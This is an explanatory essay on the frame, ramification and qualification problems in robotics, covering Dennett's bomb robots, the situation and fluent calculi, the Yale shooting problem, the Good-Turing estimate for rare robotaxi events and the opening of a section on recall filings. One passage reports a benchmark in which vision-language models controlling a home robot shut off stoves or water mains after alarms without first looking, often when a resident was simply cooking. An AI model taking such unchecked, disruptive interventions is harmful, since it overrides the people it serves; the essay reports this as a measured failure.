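# The frame problem in autonomous robots and why they misread unforeseen situations

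## What the frame problem is and why robots meet it

The frame problem, in artificial intelligence and philosophy, is the problem of keeping track of change. A machine that acts has to work out what its action changes, what stays the same and which facts matter to the decision, without going through every fact it has stored. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) named the problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, while designing a program that would choose its actions by logical proof. Philosophers then adopted the term and broadened its meaning. The problem is practical for robots because their surroundings keep changing while they compute, and a wrong conclusion leads to a physical movement.

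The usual illustration is a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot called R1 has its spare battery in a locked room with a time bomb, and both are on a wagon. R1 plans to pull the wagon out of the room to get the battery, and it does so before the bomb goes off, but the bomb comes out too. R1 has the bomb's position among its stored facts, but it has no way to work out the side effects of its actions, so its plan doesn't account for the bomb moving with the wagon.

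Its designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. It has just started to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels when the bomb explodes. These deductions are sound, but there are endlessly many of them, and R1D1 has no limit on how many it makes.

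The next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It stands outside the door, adding thousands of implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off again. R2D1 must examine each implication before labeling it irrelevant, so the filtering uses up the time it was meant to save.

More knowledge would not have saved any of the robots. Dennett imagines R1D1 with perfect probabilities for everything it could detect: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. Only the last of these matters, and R1D1 still has to find it among the others. Dennett concludes that the frame problem is separate from the problem of induction, which is how to justify our expectations about the future. An agent could have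 all the right expectations and still be unable to use the relevant one in time. The philosopher James Fetzer disagreed and classed the frame problem as one case of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls his view highly controversial.

### One name for two problems

McCarthy and Hayes had a narrower problem in mind than exploding robots. They wanted to prove that a person can start a conversation with someone by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. Their premises stated that the caller had a telephone and a telephone book, and that the other person was listed in the book and was at home. The proof failed because the premises didn't rule out that looking up a number makes the telephone disappear or sends the other person out of the house. They repaired it by adding statements that looking up a number leaves these facts unchanged.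 They called the repair ad hoc because every further action would need its own no-change statements, later called frame axioms. The logical frame problem is how to state in logic what an action does without also listing everything it leaves unchanged.

R1D1 and R2D1 face the wider relevance problem of how an agent finds the facts that matter to a decision without examining all the others. Dennett admits that he is appropriating McCarthy and Hayes's term "frame problem" for this, but argues that solving their narrower problem may only move the difficulty elsewhere. For example, if designers adopt the rule that nothing changes unless the definition of the action mentions it, they no longer need no-change statements. But the definition of pulling a wagon does not mention bombs, so in R1's model the bomb stays in the room while the real one rolls out of the door.

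The logical problem is "more-or-less solved", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and researchers who write their systems in logic have several workable solutions. Roboticists who do not store knowledge as logical sentences never faced it in their daily work. However, *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how language models reason about actions, found that common types of error closely match the frame problem and two related problems, which concern an action's indirect effects and its preconditions. The relevance problem is still disputed, including whether it affects every thinking machine or only those that reason over stored sentences.

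McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence into a part that represents the world and a part that uses the representation to decide what to do. They confined their paper to the first part, but most of the relevance problem lies in the second.

### The loop from sensing to checking

A robot makes its decisions in a loop. It senses, interprets the readings, updates its world model, chooses an action, acts and checks the result, which provides the readings for the next round. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a modular robot in similar terms. When a household robot makes tea, for example, its camera captures pixels, which it interprets as a cup on the second shelf of the cupboard. It stores that fact in its world model. A planner then chooses to take the cup out, the motors carry out the action, and a new image shows whether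 the cup is in the gripper. Some recent robots lack these separate parts because a single neural network (a vision-language-action model) turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Tsai and colleagues still use the stages for these robots, to ask where in the process a mistake arose.

The world model is the robot's internal description of its surroundings and how they change. The robot must be able to use it to answer at least two of the questions that McCarthy and Hayes listed for an intelligent program: what will happen next, and what will happen if it takes a certain action. McCarthy and Hayes opened their paper by arguing that a program needs a general representation of the world to interpret its inputs, so the model also affects what the robot perceives.

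The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the tea robot to show how awkward the update can be. When the robot takes the cup out, it has to change the cup's stored location, but it can leave the teapot's location and the room's temperature as they are. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon's location has to change too. But if the robot never recorded the spoon, it plans as if the cup were empty, because under the closed-world assumption anything the model does not record as true counts as false. This assumption spares the robot from listing everything that is not in the cup, but it also makes the robot treat things it never checked for as absent. Tsai and colleagues want household robots to treat unresolved facts as unknown rather than safe, at least where someone could get hurt or something could break. A robot that did this for every fact would get stuck deliberating, as R2D1 did.

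They also give a modern counterpart to R1, in which a robot must move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot's arm can follow a path that touches nothing and still drag the pitcher to the floor. The case is hypothetical, but the loop helps identify what went wrong. If the robot's model contains no link between cord and pitcher, interpretation failed. If the model contains the link and the robot pulls anyway, the failure came later, in predicting the effect of the movement or in acting on the prediction.

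A home is an open environment, meaning that a robot there can encounter objects, events and combinations that its designers did not list. Someone may move a chair into its planned path, a new request may arrive while it is holding a hot drink, or the floor may have less grip than usual. Early robots faced few such situations. Dennett mentions Shakey, built at the research institute SRI, whose first version worked in surroundings so bare that its program could consider every possible change one by one.

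In an open environment, the hardest step is often situational interpretation, which means judging from sensor data what is happening and how to respond. In *HomeLoop*, ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated house in which the same smoke alarm can have four causes: oil overheating in a pan, a pan in flames, someone making dinner, or a faulty sensor. The right response to a fire is to switch off the stove and call emergency services, but if someone is just cooking, the stove should be left alone. The researchers put six vision-language models, which take in images and text, in charge of a robot and the house's networked devices. After smoke and leak alarms, three of the six (Astra, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 and Luna 6) gave 40 commands to shut off the stove or the water main, 39 of them before the model had taken any image. In 22 of the 40 cases, the cause was harmless or the sensor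 was faulty.

ElMallah and colleagues count this as a failure because the resident is there and the robot can look before acting, though one could defend it as a sensible reflex, since a spoiled meal is less serious than a fire. In the heating-pan task, the robot has 170 seconds from the alarm until the pan ignites, and the simulation stops its clock while the model reasons. When the resident was cooking, Astra did look, but it recognised what was happening about 15 seconds after it had turned off the stove.

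The same experiment also measures brittleness, meaning good performance in expected conditions that drops sharply when those conditions change slightly. Gemma 4 31B, a model with public weights, made no forbidden intervention in the main run in the original house. ElMallah and colleagues then tested it in ten other homes, on 174 combinations of home and task. It passed 42.0% of them, compared with the 60.3% predicted from its results in the original house. In seven of the eight homes that included the cooking task, it switched off the stove while the resident was using it. A scripted agent with access to the simulator's state completed all 174, so the tasks were feasible. The 60.3% rests on a single run of each task, so chance may explain part of the gap. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of closely related models that output movements directly, points to a likely cause. These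 models still tend to memorise training scenes instead of generalising from them, which makes benchmark success a poor guide to safety in a real home.

Fallback is what a robot does when it cannot continue as planned, such as stopping or pulling over. Remote assistance is help from human staff who answer the robot's queries or suggest a course of action from a distance. For road vehicles, the British standards body BSI (2023) does not count driving, fallback or urgent safety interventions as remote assistance.

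### Why the model is always incomplete

Some gaps in a world model come from the sensors. A robot sees only a little at a time. The head camera in the *HomeLoop* experiments covers 69 degrees horizontally, and the system does not detect a person lying in a dark room. Sensors also give false readings. One of the simulated smoke sensors reports smoke in a clear kitchen, and a robot that has only this reading cannot tell that it is false.

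Other gaps in a robot's knowledge appear after it has looked, because the world changes while its camera is pointing elsewhere and because its records often describe what it tried to do, not what it achieved. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later, someone asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. Because the cloth is folded, the robot cannot tell at a glance whether any paint remains, and an entry reading "cleaned" may only mean that the rinsing began.

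Robots are also limited by the categories they use to describe a scene, which better cameras don't change. In *HomeLoop* a detector reports objects, people and their postures, but it has no label for fire, smoke or water. When ElMallah and colleagues took away the images and left only the detector's output, Astra passed 9 of 20 tasks instead of 12, in one run of each. Among other errors, it called emergency services for a resident asleep in bed. The detector, whose labels came from the simulator's own record of the scene, had correctly reported that the person was lying down, but its vocabulary couldn't describe what the person was lying on. Designers fixed that vocabulary by hand, but when a model learns its categories from training data, it is harder to see what they leave out.

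Adding sensors and labels would close some of these gaps, but every addition also gives the robot more facts to sort through, which was R2D1's problem. We therefore need to explain why change and relevance are so hard to compute, when people handle both while making a sandwich, and why designers cannot avoid the difficulty by programming a response to every situation in advance.

A third question is what happens when several unusual circumstances coincide. In an extension of Tsai and colleagues' lamp example, the robot notices the caught cord and puts off moving the lamp. Another task then interrupts it, and when it returns, it relies on an earlier approval and has lost the information about the cord. The small test in *HomeLoop* found no clear sign that such problems compound. When a grocery delivery coincided with a pan fire or a false alarm, the two models that ElMallah and colleagues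 tested failed mostly in the same ways as on the single tasks.

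## Representing what an action changes and what it leaves alone

McCarthy and Hayes wrote their telephone proof in the situation calculus, a notation McCarthy had devised in 1963 for describing change in ordinary logic. Its basic elements are situations, actions and fluents. A fluent is a property that can change over time, such as the colour of a block or the position of a cup. The expression do(a,s) stands for the situation that results when action a happens in situation s. Painting block A blue in the starting situation S0 results in do(Paint(A,Blue), S0), and then moving the block to the garden results in do(Move(A,Garden), do(Paint(A,Blue), S0)).

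McCarthy and Hayes defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant, and added that nobody would ever describe one completely. Most researchers now use a later definition by the logician Raymond Reiter, in which a situation is a finite sequence of actions, or a history. Painting a block red and then blue therefore produces a different situation from painting it blue straight away, even though the block ends up looking the same. Under this definition, a robot's situation contains only the actions that someone has put into the sequence.

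### Why effect rules are not enough

The paint-and-move example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy needs only two rules, one for the effect of painting and one for the effect of moving:

Colour(x, c, do(Paint(x,c), s))

Position(x, p, do(Move(x,p), s))

Block A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue block in the garden, but the rules for painting and moving imply only that the block is in the garden. In classical logic, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every world that satisfies the premises, and both rules hold in a world where moving a block turns it green. The rules also don't imply that the block is still in the house after it is painted.

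The obvious repair is to add two frame axioms: moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, and painting an object leaves its position unchanged. It then follows that the block is blue and in the garden. But with M kinds of action and N kinds of fluent, a designer has to write almost M × N of these axioms, because most actions leave most fluents alone. With 100 actions and 200 fluents, there are 20,000 pairs, and if each action changes three fluents, 19,700 of those pairs need a frame axiom. Adding more blocks doesn't require more axioms, since each axiom covers all blocks, but each new kind of action can require up to 200 more.

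If a designer forgets one of the 20,000 frame axioms, the robot cannot prove something obvious. Frame axioms can also be false. For example, the axiom that moving a block doesn't change its colour is false if the block is moved into a pot of paint.

### The STRIPS rule

McCarthy and Hayes had already done this count and suggested a solution. They would attach a number of fluents to a "frame", describe each action by the fluents it changes, and assume all the others stay the same. The problem's name presumably comes from this "frame". STRIPS, the planning program that researchers at SRI wrote for the robot Shakey, implemented much the same idea. In the simplified textbook version, the program stores the current state as a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. To move block A to the garden, the program deletes Position(A,House),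 adds Position(A,Garden) and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. The block stays blue because Colour(A,Blue) is still on the list.

This removes the frame axioms, and many planners have used some version of it since. However, the rule that only listed effects occur is part of the program's procedure for editing lists, not a statement in the logic, so nobody can prove anything from it or combine it with other knowledge. The simplified form also makes the closed-world assumption, so if Closed(Door3) is missing from the list, the door counts as open.

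### Circumscription and the Yale shooting problem

Logicians wanted to state the rule itself, that a fact stays as it was unless there is reason to think otherwise. They call this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion, so it cannot express this law, which has an open-ended set of exceptions. A robot should conclude that the moved block is still blue, but withdraw that conclusion when it learns about the paint pot.

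Several logics that allow such withdrawals appeared around 1980. Reiter (1978), in *On Reasoning by Default*, treated the law of inertia as one kind of default reasoning alongside the closed-world assumption. McCarthy's version, circumscription, uses a predicate Ab for "abnormal". If a fact holds before an event and is not abnormal with respect to that event, it holds afterwards. Circumscription then keeps only the histories in which the set of abnormalities is as small as the axioms permit. A designer writes down which facts an action changes, and minimising Ab is supposed to ensure that the others persist.

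Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested default reasoning on a simple story with an obvious right answer. It became known as the Yale shooting problem, after the university where both worked. A man, whom later writers call Fred, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots him. Under the axioms, a gun is loaded after loading, and shooting Fred with a loaded gun kills him and counts as abnormal with respect to his being alive. A fact persists through an action unless the action is abnormal with respect to that fact. Waiting has no listed effect.

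Working forward gives the expected result. Nothing makes loading abnormal for Fred, so he is alive afterwards, and the gun is loaded. Nothing makes waiting abnormal for either of them, so both facts persist. Then the shot kills him, which is the one abnormality in the story. But a second history also satisfies every axiom:

| | Expected history | Unwanted history |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
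| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun no longer loaded |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The one abnormality | Fred's life, at the shot | The gun's load, during the wait |

Each history has a single abnormality, and neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so circumscription keeps both histories. A conclusion follows only if it holds in every remaining history, so it doesn't follow that Fred is dead, only that either he died or the gun became unloaded without explanation during the wait.

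The unwanted history comes from making the assumptions in the wrong order. If we start at the end and assume that Fred stays alive through the shot, then the gun cannot have been loaded, so it must have become unloaded earlier. People make such assumptions in the order in which the events occur, but minimising Ab ignores order. A household robot that fills a kettle, waits and pours would have the same problem, because in one of the remaining histories the water vanishes during the wait.

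Hanks and McDermott showed that the failure also occurs in Reiter's default logic and in a third logic that McDermott had helped to develop. They concluded that all three were inherently incapable of this kind of reasoning. According to Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, this conclusion was too strong. Their default-logic version still used the abnormality predicate, so it did not test Reiter's own proposal, the frame default. This rule of inference concludes that a fact holds after an action if it held before the action and it is consistent to assume that it still holds.

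Researchers later found that they could write such defaults as rules in logic programs. Lifschitz gives the example of a room with Alice inside and Bob outside, which Bob then enters. One rule puts anyone who enters in the room, and another keeps anyone who was in the room there unless the program can derive that they are out. A query in the programming language Prolog for who is now in the room returns Bob and Alice. Logic programs also treat effects as one-way rules, which blocks the unwanted history in the Yale shooting example. If "shooting with a loaded gun kills" is written as an ordinary implication, one can infer from Fred's survival that the gun was unloaded. A one-way rule allows only the inference from the shot to the death, so the program cannot derive that the gun lost its load.

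### Reiter's successor state axioms

Other researchers gave up general-purpose defaults and looked at how people write effect rules. Suppose entering is the only action in the domain that affects who is in the room. Then anyone who is in the room now but wasn't before must have entered, and nobody who was in the room can have left. Statements of this kind are called explanation closure axioms. They are written in classical logic, and Lifschitz describes how to generate them mechanically from the effect rules.

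In 1991 Reiter combined the effects and the closure into one axiom for each fluent. For a fluent F and an action a that is possible in situation s, the successor state axiom is

F(do(a,s)) ↔ γ⁺(a,s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a,s))

Here γ⁺(a,s) stands for all the conditions under which a makes F true, and γ⁻(a,s) for all the conditions under which a makes F false. F holds after the action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. For the painted block, the two axioms are

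Colour(x, c, do(a,s)) ↔ a = Paint(x,c) ∨ [Colour(x,c,s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = Paint(x,d) ∧ d ≠ c)]

Position(x, p, do(a,s)) ↔ a = Move(x,p) ∨ [Position(x,p,s) ∧ ¬∃q (a = Move(x,q) ∧ q ≠ p)]

The symbols ¬∃d mean "there is no d such that". Call the situation after the painting S1 and the one after the move S2. In S1 the block is blue, because the action was Paint(A,Blue). It is no longer red, because someone painted it another colour. It is still in the house, because it was there before and nobody moved it. In S2 the block is in the garden, because the action was Move(A,Garden). It is still blue, because it was blue in S1 and the action was not a painting. The bare effect rules could not prove that the block stays blue, but the proof now takes two lines. It also needs the assumption that different names stand for different things, which rules out Move(A,Garden) being an act of painting.

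This approach also gives the correct result for the Yale shooting problem. If only an unloading action can unload a gun, a gun that was loaded before a wait is still loaded after it, and the shot kills Fred.

Each action also needs a precondition axiom, which states when the action is possible. With 200 fluents and 100 actions, the total is about 300 axioms, compared with about 20,000 for the frame axioms alone. Each fluent's axiom is longer because it must list everything that affects the fluent, but the combined length grows with the number of effects, not the number of non-effects. A designer who remembers the paint pot edits one axiom, adding "a moves x into a pot of paint of colour c" to the causes of being coloured c and making the matching change to the causes of losing a colour.

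One has to edit the existing axiom, though, because these axioms use classical logic and adding the paint pot as an extra premise would contradict it. In a logic program, one can just add a rule.

### The assumption that every cause is on the list

All the saving comes from the words "only if". Under the effect rules, painting already makes a thing blue. Reiter's axiom adds that nothing else can make it blue, and the designer has to get this claim about the world right. The claim is easy to check in a domain with two kinds of action.

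Suppose a robot puts a cup on a table and goes to fetch the kettle. While the robot is away, someone puts the cup in the sink. If the axiom for the cup's position lists only the robot's own movements, the robot can prove that the cup is still on the table. The proof is valid, but its conclusion is false because it relies on a false axiom, which omits other ways the cup can move.

Adding "a person moves x" to the list of causes makes the axiom true, or at least closer to true, but the robot still reaches for a cup that is not there. A situation in Reiter's sense is a sequence of actions, and the robot's sequence doesn't include actions it never observed. Brachman and Levesque (2005) list this among the limitations of the basic situation calculus, which has only known actions and no hidden outside actions or unnamed events. The designer could add a catch-all cause, so that anything may have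 moved while the robot was looking elsewhere. But the robot could then no longer prove that anything stays put, which is the same problem McCarthy and Hayes had in their telephone example.

The robot gets the spoon in the teacup wrong for another reason. Under a complete axiom for position, an object moves when someone moves it or a container that it is in. Even with that axiom and a full record of what everyone did, the robot can't work out where the spoon is without the starting fact that the spoon was in the cup, because the axiom only carries facts from one situation to the next. Dropping the closed-world assumption would stop the robot from treating the cup as empty, but it could then prove neither that the spoon moved nor that it stayed.

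### Side effects and simultaneous actions

Moving the spoon by moving the cup is an instance of the ramification problem, the problem of representing an action's indirect effects. *The Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 2000), which presents a specification language for robots, describes the general case, in which moving an object also moves everything on top of it, attached to it or inside it. A designer can write each such effect directly into the successor state axioms, as in the last paragraph. R1 would have predicted that the bomb would move with the wagon if its designers had included a clause for things that rest on other things. But indirect effects can cause further effects. If the spoon is wet, for example, it may drip on a letter. The designer has to trace every such chain in advance and attach its final effect to the action that starts it.

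It seems more economical to state one general constraint, that whatever is inside a container is where the container is, and let the robot derive the rest. But a theory of indirect effects also has to represent which change causes which, and the constraint alone doesn't. After the cup has moved, the constraint holds if the spoon has moved with it, but it also holds if the spoon has stayed in the cupboard and is no longer inside the cup. In both cases one fluent persists and another changes, so minimising change doesn't rule out either. If a successor state axiom lists only direct movements of the spoon, it implies that the spoon stayed put, and the robot can then prove that taking the cup out emptied it.

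Simultaneous actions pose a more basic problem, since do(a,s) takes only one action. Suppose two people stand at opposite ends of a table with a full cup of tea on it. If either person lifts alone, the table tilts and the tea spills. If they lift together, the table rises level and the tea stays in the cup. Treating the two lifts as a sequence predicts a spill at the first step. Adding up their separate effects also predicts a spill, and misses that the whole table is now off the floor.

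Thielscher distinguishes two ways that performing actions together can change their effects. Some effects appear only when actions occur together, and his example is lifting a large object from two sides. Other effects disappear, because concurrent actions can cancel each other out. Listing the effects of every combination is impractical, because 100 actions already give 4,950 pairs, before counting larger groups. The usual compromise is to assume by default that the effects of joint actions add up, and to write exceptions for those that don't.

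The table needs at least two exceptions, one for the rise and one for the spill. It also needs a rule for the indirect effect that lifting the table also lifts the cup. Timing matters too, because the tea may still spill if one person starts half a second early. The basic calculus cannot represent this because, as Brachman and Levesque point out, it cannot express how long actions take or when they occur.

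### What the fluent calculus added for robots

A short description of change doesn't guarantee a short computation. If a robot with 200 fluents needs the full state of the world at the end of a ten-step plan, it evaluates 200 successor state axioms per step, or 2,000 in all, and most of them show only that a fluent hasn't changed. In *Towards State Update Axioms*, Thielscher (1998) describes these axioms as an optimal solution to only the representational side of the frame problem. They leave open what he calls the inferential frame problem, which is how to compute the new state without deriving each unchanged fact separately. A robot that needs the value of only one fluent can avoid most of this work by tracing that fluent back through the history to S0, but the history gets long when a robot runs all day.

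The fluent calculus deals with this by turning a whole state into a single expression, built by joining fluents with the symbol ∘. Each action then has an equation that relates the state before it to the state after it. For the move to the garden, the equation is

State(S2) ∘ Position(A,House) = State(S1) ∘ Position(A,Garden)

The new state plus the fact that stopped being true equals the old state plus the fact that became true. If State(S1) is Colour(A,Blue) ∘ Position(A,House) ∘ z, where z stands for everything else, then State(S2) is Colour(A,Blue) ∘ Position(A,Garden) ∘ z. The colour and z carry over without a separate inference for each fact. This is very close to what STRIPS does with its lists, but it is a statement in logic, and z may include facts that the robot doesn't know.

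Cognitive robotics, which uses such languages to program robots at the level of tasks and plans, needed that last feature most. Thielscher's *Representing the Knowledge of a Robot* describes what a robot knows by the set of states it considers possible. The robot knows a fact if the fact holds in all of those states. If it knows that Door 1 is closed and Door 2 is open but has no information about Door 3, the set includes states with Door 3 open and states with Door 3 closed. Sensing Door 3 changes nothing in the world, but it eliminates every state that doesn't match the door's actual position, so the robot then knows whether the door is open.

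The formalism separates what an action does from what the robot knows about it. Thielscher illustrates this with two robots at a closed door with a button beside it. The button opens the door if it is closed and closes it if it is open. Blindie knows how the button works but cannot sense the door, so it can never know whether pressing would help. Dumbie can see that the door is closed but doesn't know that the button controls it. A single press would let either robot into the room, but neither can work out a plan that is sure to get it there without help. The basic situation calculus would not show this failure, because its axioms describe only the door and the button.

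The robot can use this method when it doesn't know whether there is a spoon in the cup. It considers some states with a spoon in the cup and some without, looks into the cup, and discards the states that don't match what it sees. This works only if someone has given the robot a fluent for whether a spoon is in a cup.

The cup in the sink is harder to handle because Thielscher assumes that a robot's knowledge, though it may be incomplete, is correct, meaning that the actual state is always among those the robot considers possible. If someone moves the cup while the robot is away, this assumption fails, because the cup is on the table in every state the robot considers possible. When the robot returns and sees no cup on the table, sensing eliminates every state that disagrees with the observation, which leaves none. The robot is defined as knowing whatever holds in all the states it considers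 possible, and any fact holds throughout an empty set. It therefore knows everything, including that the cup is on the table and that it isn't. A robot in a real kitchen would need some way to revise its history.

Thielscher also set out to combine theories that researchers had mostly developed in isolation. By 2000 these covered uncertain outcomes, sensing, indirect effects and concurrent actions, and he considered joining them as hard as extending them. He presented his version of the fluent calculus as the first theory to cover all these topics uniformly. His running example is a robot that delivers objects between offices. Its five actions are going to a door, opening it, entering a room, picking something up and dropping it. The axioms include a complete list of the rooms and doors.

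### How much of the problem is solved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the technical problem is more or less solved, citing Murray Shanahan's 1997 book, *Solving the Frame Problem*, and the article by Lifschitz. Shanahan also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, so his book is not independent support for it. The claim is still easy to check, because Lifschitz defines the problem as narrowly as McCarthy and Hayes did. Successor state axioms, the frame default in a logic program and the equations of the fluent calculus all solve the problem in that sense, and all give the correct result for the Yale story. The encyclopedia holds a full solution to a higher standard, requiring it to handle concurrent actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects, and it describes several existing solutions as adequate for research in logic-based AI.

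One contributor to the *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation*, an online debate among researchers on reasoning about action, complained of "the miserable state of research" in the area and recommended their own article, "The Problems with Solutions to the Frame Problem". Their argument was about how to judge whole research programmes, and it doesn't show that any of the solutions above gives a wrong answer on the cases it was built for.

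The philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned whether most things stay the same when something happens. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so turning off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. Shanahan replied that this is no problem for the logic, and he is right, since one short axiom covers all the fridgeons. But the example shows that the law of inertia holds only relative to a choice of fluents. With sensible fluents, such as colour and position, most actions change very little. None of the formalisms determines which fluents are sensible, so the designer has to choose them.

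The solutions give a compact and correct way to work out the consequences of a description, provided the description is right. In some settings a designer can meet that condition. Lifschitz's talk *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem* shows a frame default for signals on wires, under which a wire keeps its value from one moment to the next unless the program derives that it doesn't. An engineer who designed the circuit knows nearly everything that can change a wire's value, but nobody has a comparably complete list of what can change the state of a cup on a kitchen table.

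## Why situations cannot all be listed in advance

An action's precondition axiom has to list everything that must be true for the action to work. The qualification problem is that nobody can finish that list. McCarthy used a rowboat as his example in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*. To cross a river in one, a person needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. McCarthy noted that even after adding so many conditions that the rule is almost impossible to apply, anyone can still think of another.

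Each condition in a rule depends on further conditions. An oar with a small crack may last for one river crossing but not for two, so a rule about broken oars must also account for the width of the river and the strength of the current. The current may depend on whether someone has opened a dam upstream. A robot that followed such a rule literally would have to confirm every condition before it could leave the bank.

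McCarthy also used the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat them. McCarthy imagines giving this puzzle to a man who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but the man replies that it doesn't rule one out either. When McCarthy excludes bridges, the man proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When McCarthy tells him the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. In classical logic he is right every time, because no sentence of the puzzle excludes a bridge or a sea monster.

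One could add a sentence saying that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it. McCarthy called this cheating, since people solve the puzzle without it. He wanted a rule that assumes things are normal: a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. For moving blocks, his version of the rule is

∀z ¬prevents(z, move(x,y), s) → on(x, y, result(move(x,y), s))

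A robot can be given the rule that if nothing prevents moving x onto y in situation s, then x is on y afterwards. Separate statements describe what can prevent the move, such as another block lying on top of x. Circumscription then assumes as few obstacles as the facts allow, just as it minimised abnormalities in the Yale shooting problem, so the robot acts unless its facts imply an obstacle. If it later learns of a new obstacle, such as a leak, nobody has to rewrite the rule.

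So a default rule lets the robot act on an unfinished list without finishing it. McCarthy was clear that the robot's conclusion is correct only if it has taken all the relevant facts into account. Convention guarantees this in a puzzle, but he wrote that at a real river one would treat the conclusion as a hypothesis. A robot that doesn't know the boat leaks will row off just as it would in a sound one.

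Some of McCarthy's contemporaries suggested giving the bridge a low probability instead. He answered that people settle on the normal reading before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so there is no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. That is a good answer for one person solving one puzzle, but a company with thousands of robots can at least count how often its robots have met unforeseen situations.

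### A billion scenes from thirty conditions

The designers of a robotaxi might describe a street scene with thirty yes/no conditions, such as whether the road is flooded, whether a school bus is flashing its lights and whether a police officer is directing traffic. Thirty conditions make 2³⁰ possible scenes, or about 1.07 billion. Reviewing one scene per second would take 34 years, and adding one more condition would double the time.

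Most of these scenes are very unlikely, though. If each condition is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, the scenes divide up as follows:

| Unusual conditions present | Possible scenes | Share of scenes the car meets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 74.0% |
| One | 30 | 22.4% |
| Two | 435 | 3.3% |
| Three | 4,060 | 0.31% |
| Four or more | about 1.07 billion | 0.02% |

About 3.6% of scenes contain two or more unusual conditions. The table also gives some support for writing lists. A team that checked the ordinary scene and every single condition, pair and triple would have 4,526 scenes to check, covering 99.98% of the driving. That is a lot of work, but a large company could do it.

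The remaining 0.02% is about one scene in 4,500. A fleet that passes through 100,000 scenes a day would meet about 22 of these. Most would be combinations it had never met, because a particular set of four conditions turns up only about once in 130 million scenes.

The assumptions are also too optimistic. Unusual conditions tend to occur together. A storm can flood a road, bring down a tree and draw emergency crews, and a blackout like the one in San Francisco puts out many traffic lights at once. A yes/no condition also leaves out detail. A school bus 50 metres ahead in clear view and a school bus half hidden behind a lorry count as the same scene, but the car's cameras may handle only one of them well. Above all, the calculation includes only the thirty conditions that somebody thought of.

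### The long tail of rare events

Philip Koopman, a professor who studies the safety of self-driving cars, calls the remaining situations a long tail, meaning many kinds of events that are each very rare but together happen often enough to matter. In an interview with the Arizona television station ABC15, he predicted that rare events would matter more as robotaxis drive more, and said that the cars make "robot mistakes".

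How much testing helps depends on how many types of rare situation there are and how often each occurs. If two fleets each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles, each will have met about 500 after 500 million miles. In one fleet, the surprises come from 50 equally common types, so the engineers have seen each type about ten times and can fix practically all of them. In the other, they come from 50,000 equally common types. The engineers have seen about 1% of these, nearly all of them once, so fixing every type they have seen would still leave about 99% of the danger.

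The engineers don't know how many types there are, but they can still tell which kind of fleet they have. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is

P(next surprise is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of surprises so far and N₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. The reasoning is simple. Take one surprise out of the log and check whether its type still appears among the rest. It will be missing only if that type occurred once, so N₁ of the N surprises would have been new if they had come last. For the fleet with 50 types the estimate is close to zero, and for the one with 50,000 it is about 99%.

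Real logs would presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a fleet has logged 2,000 surprises, and 90 of them are each the only one of their type. The chance that the next surprise is of a new type is then about 90/2,000, or 4.5%. If the fleet logs 200 surprises a week, the engineers should expect about nine new types in the coming week.

The estimate doesn't identify the nine or show whether any of them is dangerous. It holds only if future surprises come from the same mix as past ones, which stops being true when the company enters a new city or changes its software. The estimate also depends on how people sort the log, since "object on the road" is one type but "mattress on the road" and "ladder on the road" are two. And the log contains only surprises that somebody noticed, so a car that drives into a closed lane because it didn't recognise the closure won't log anything unusual.

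### What the recall filings record

Most of the best-documented robotaxi failures of 2025 and 2026 happened in situations the designers had already thought of, even though the qualification problem leads one to expect failures in situations nobody wrote down.

Nearly all of them involve Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs by far the largest commercial robotaxi fleet in the United States. When Waymo recalls vehicles, it usually updates their software or limits where they drive. It also has to describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo's own descriptions may favor the company, but they are specific enough to show what kind of failure occurred.

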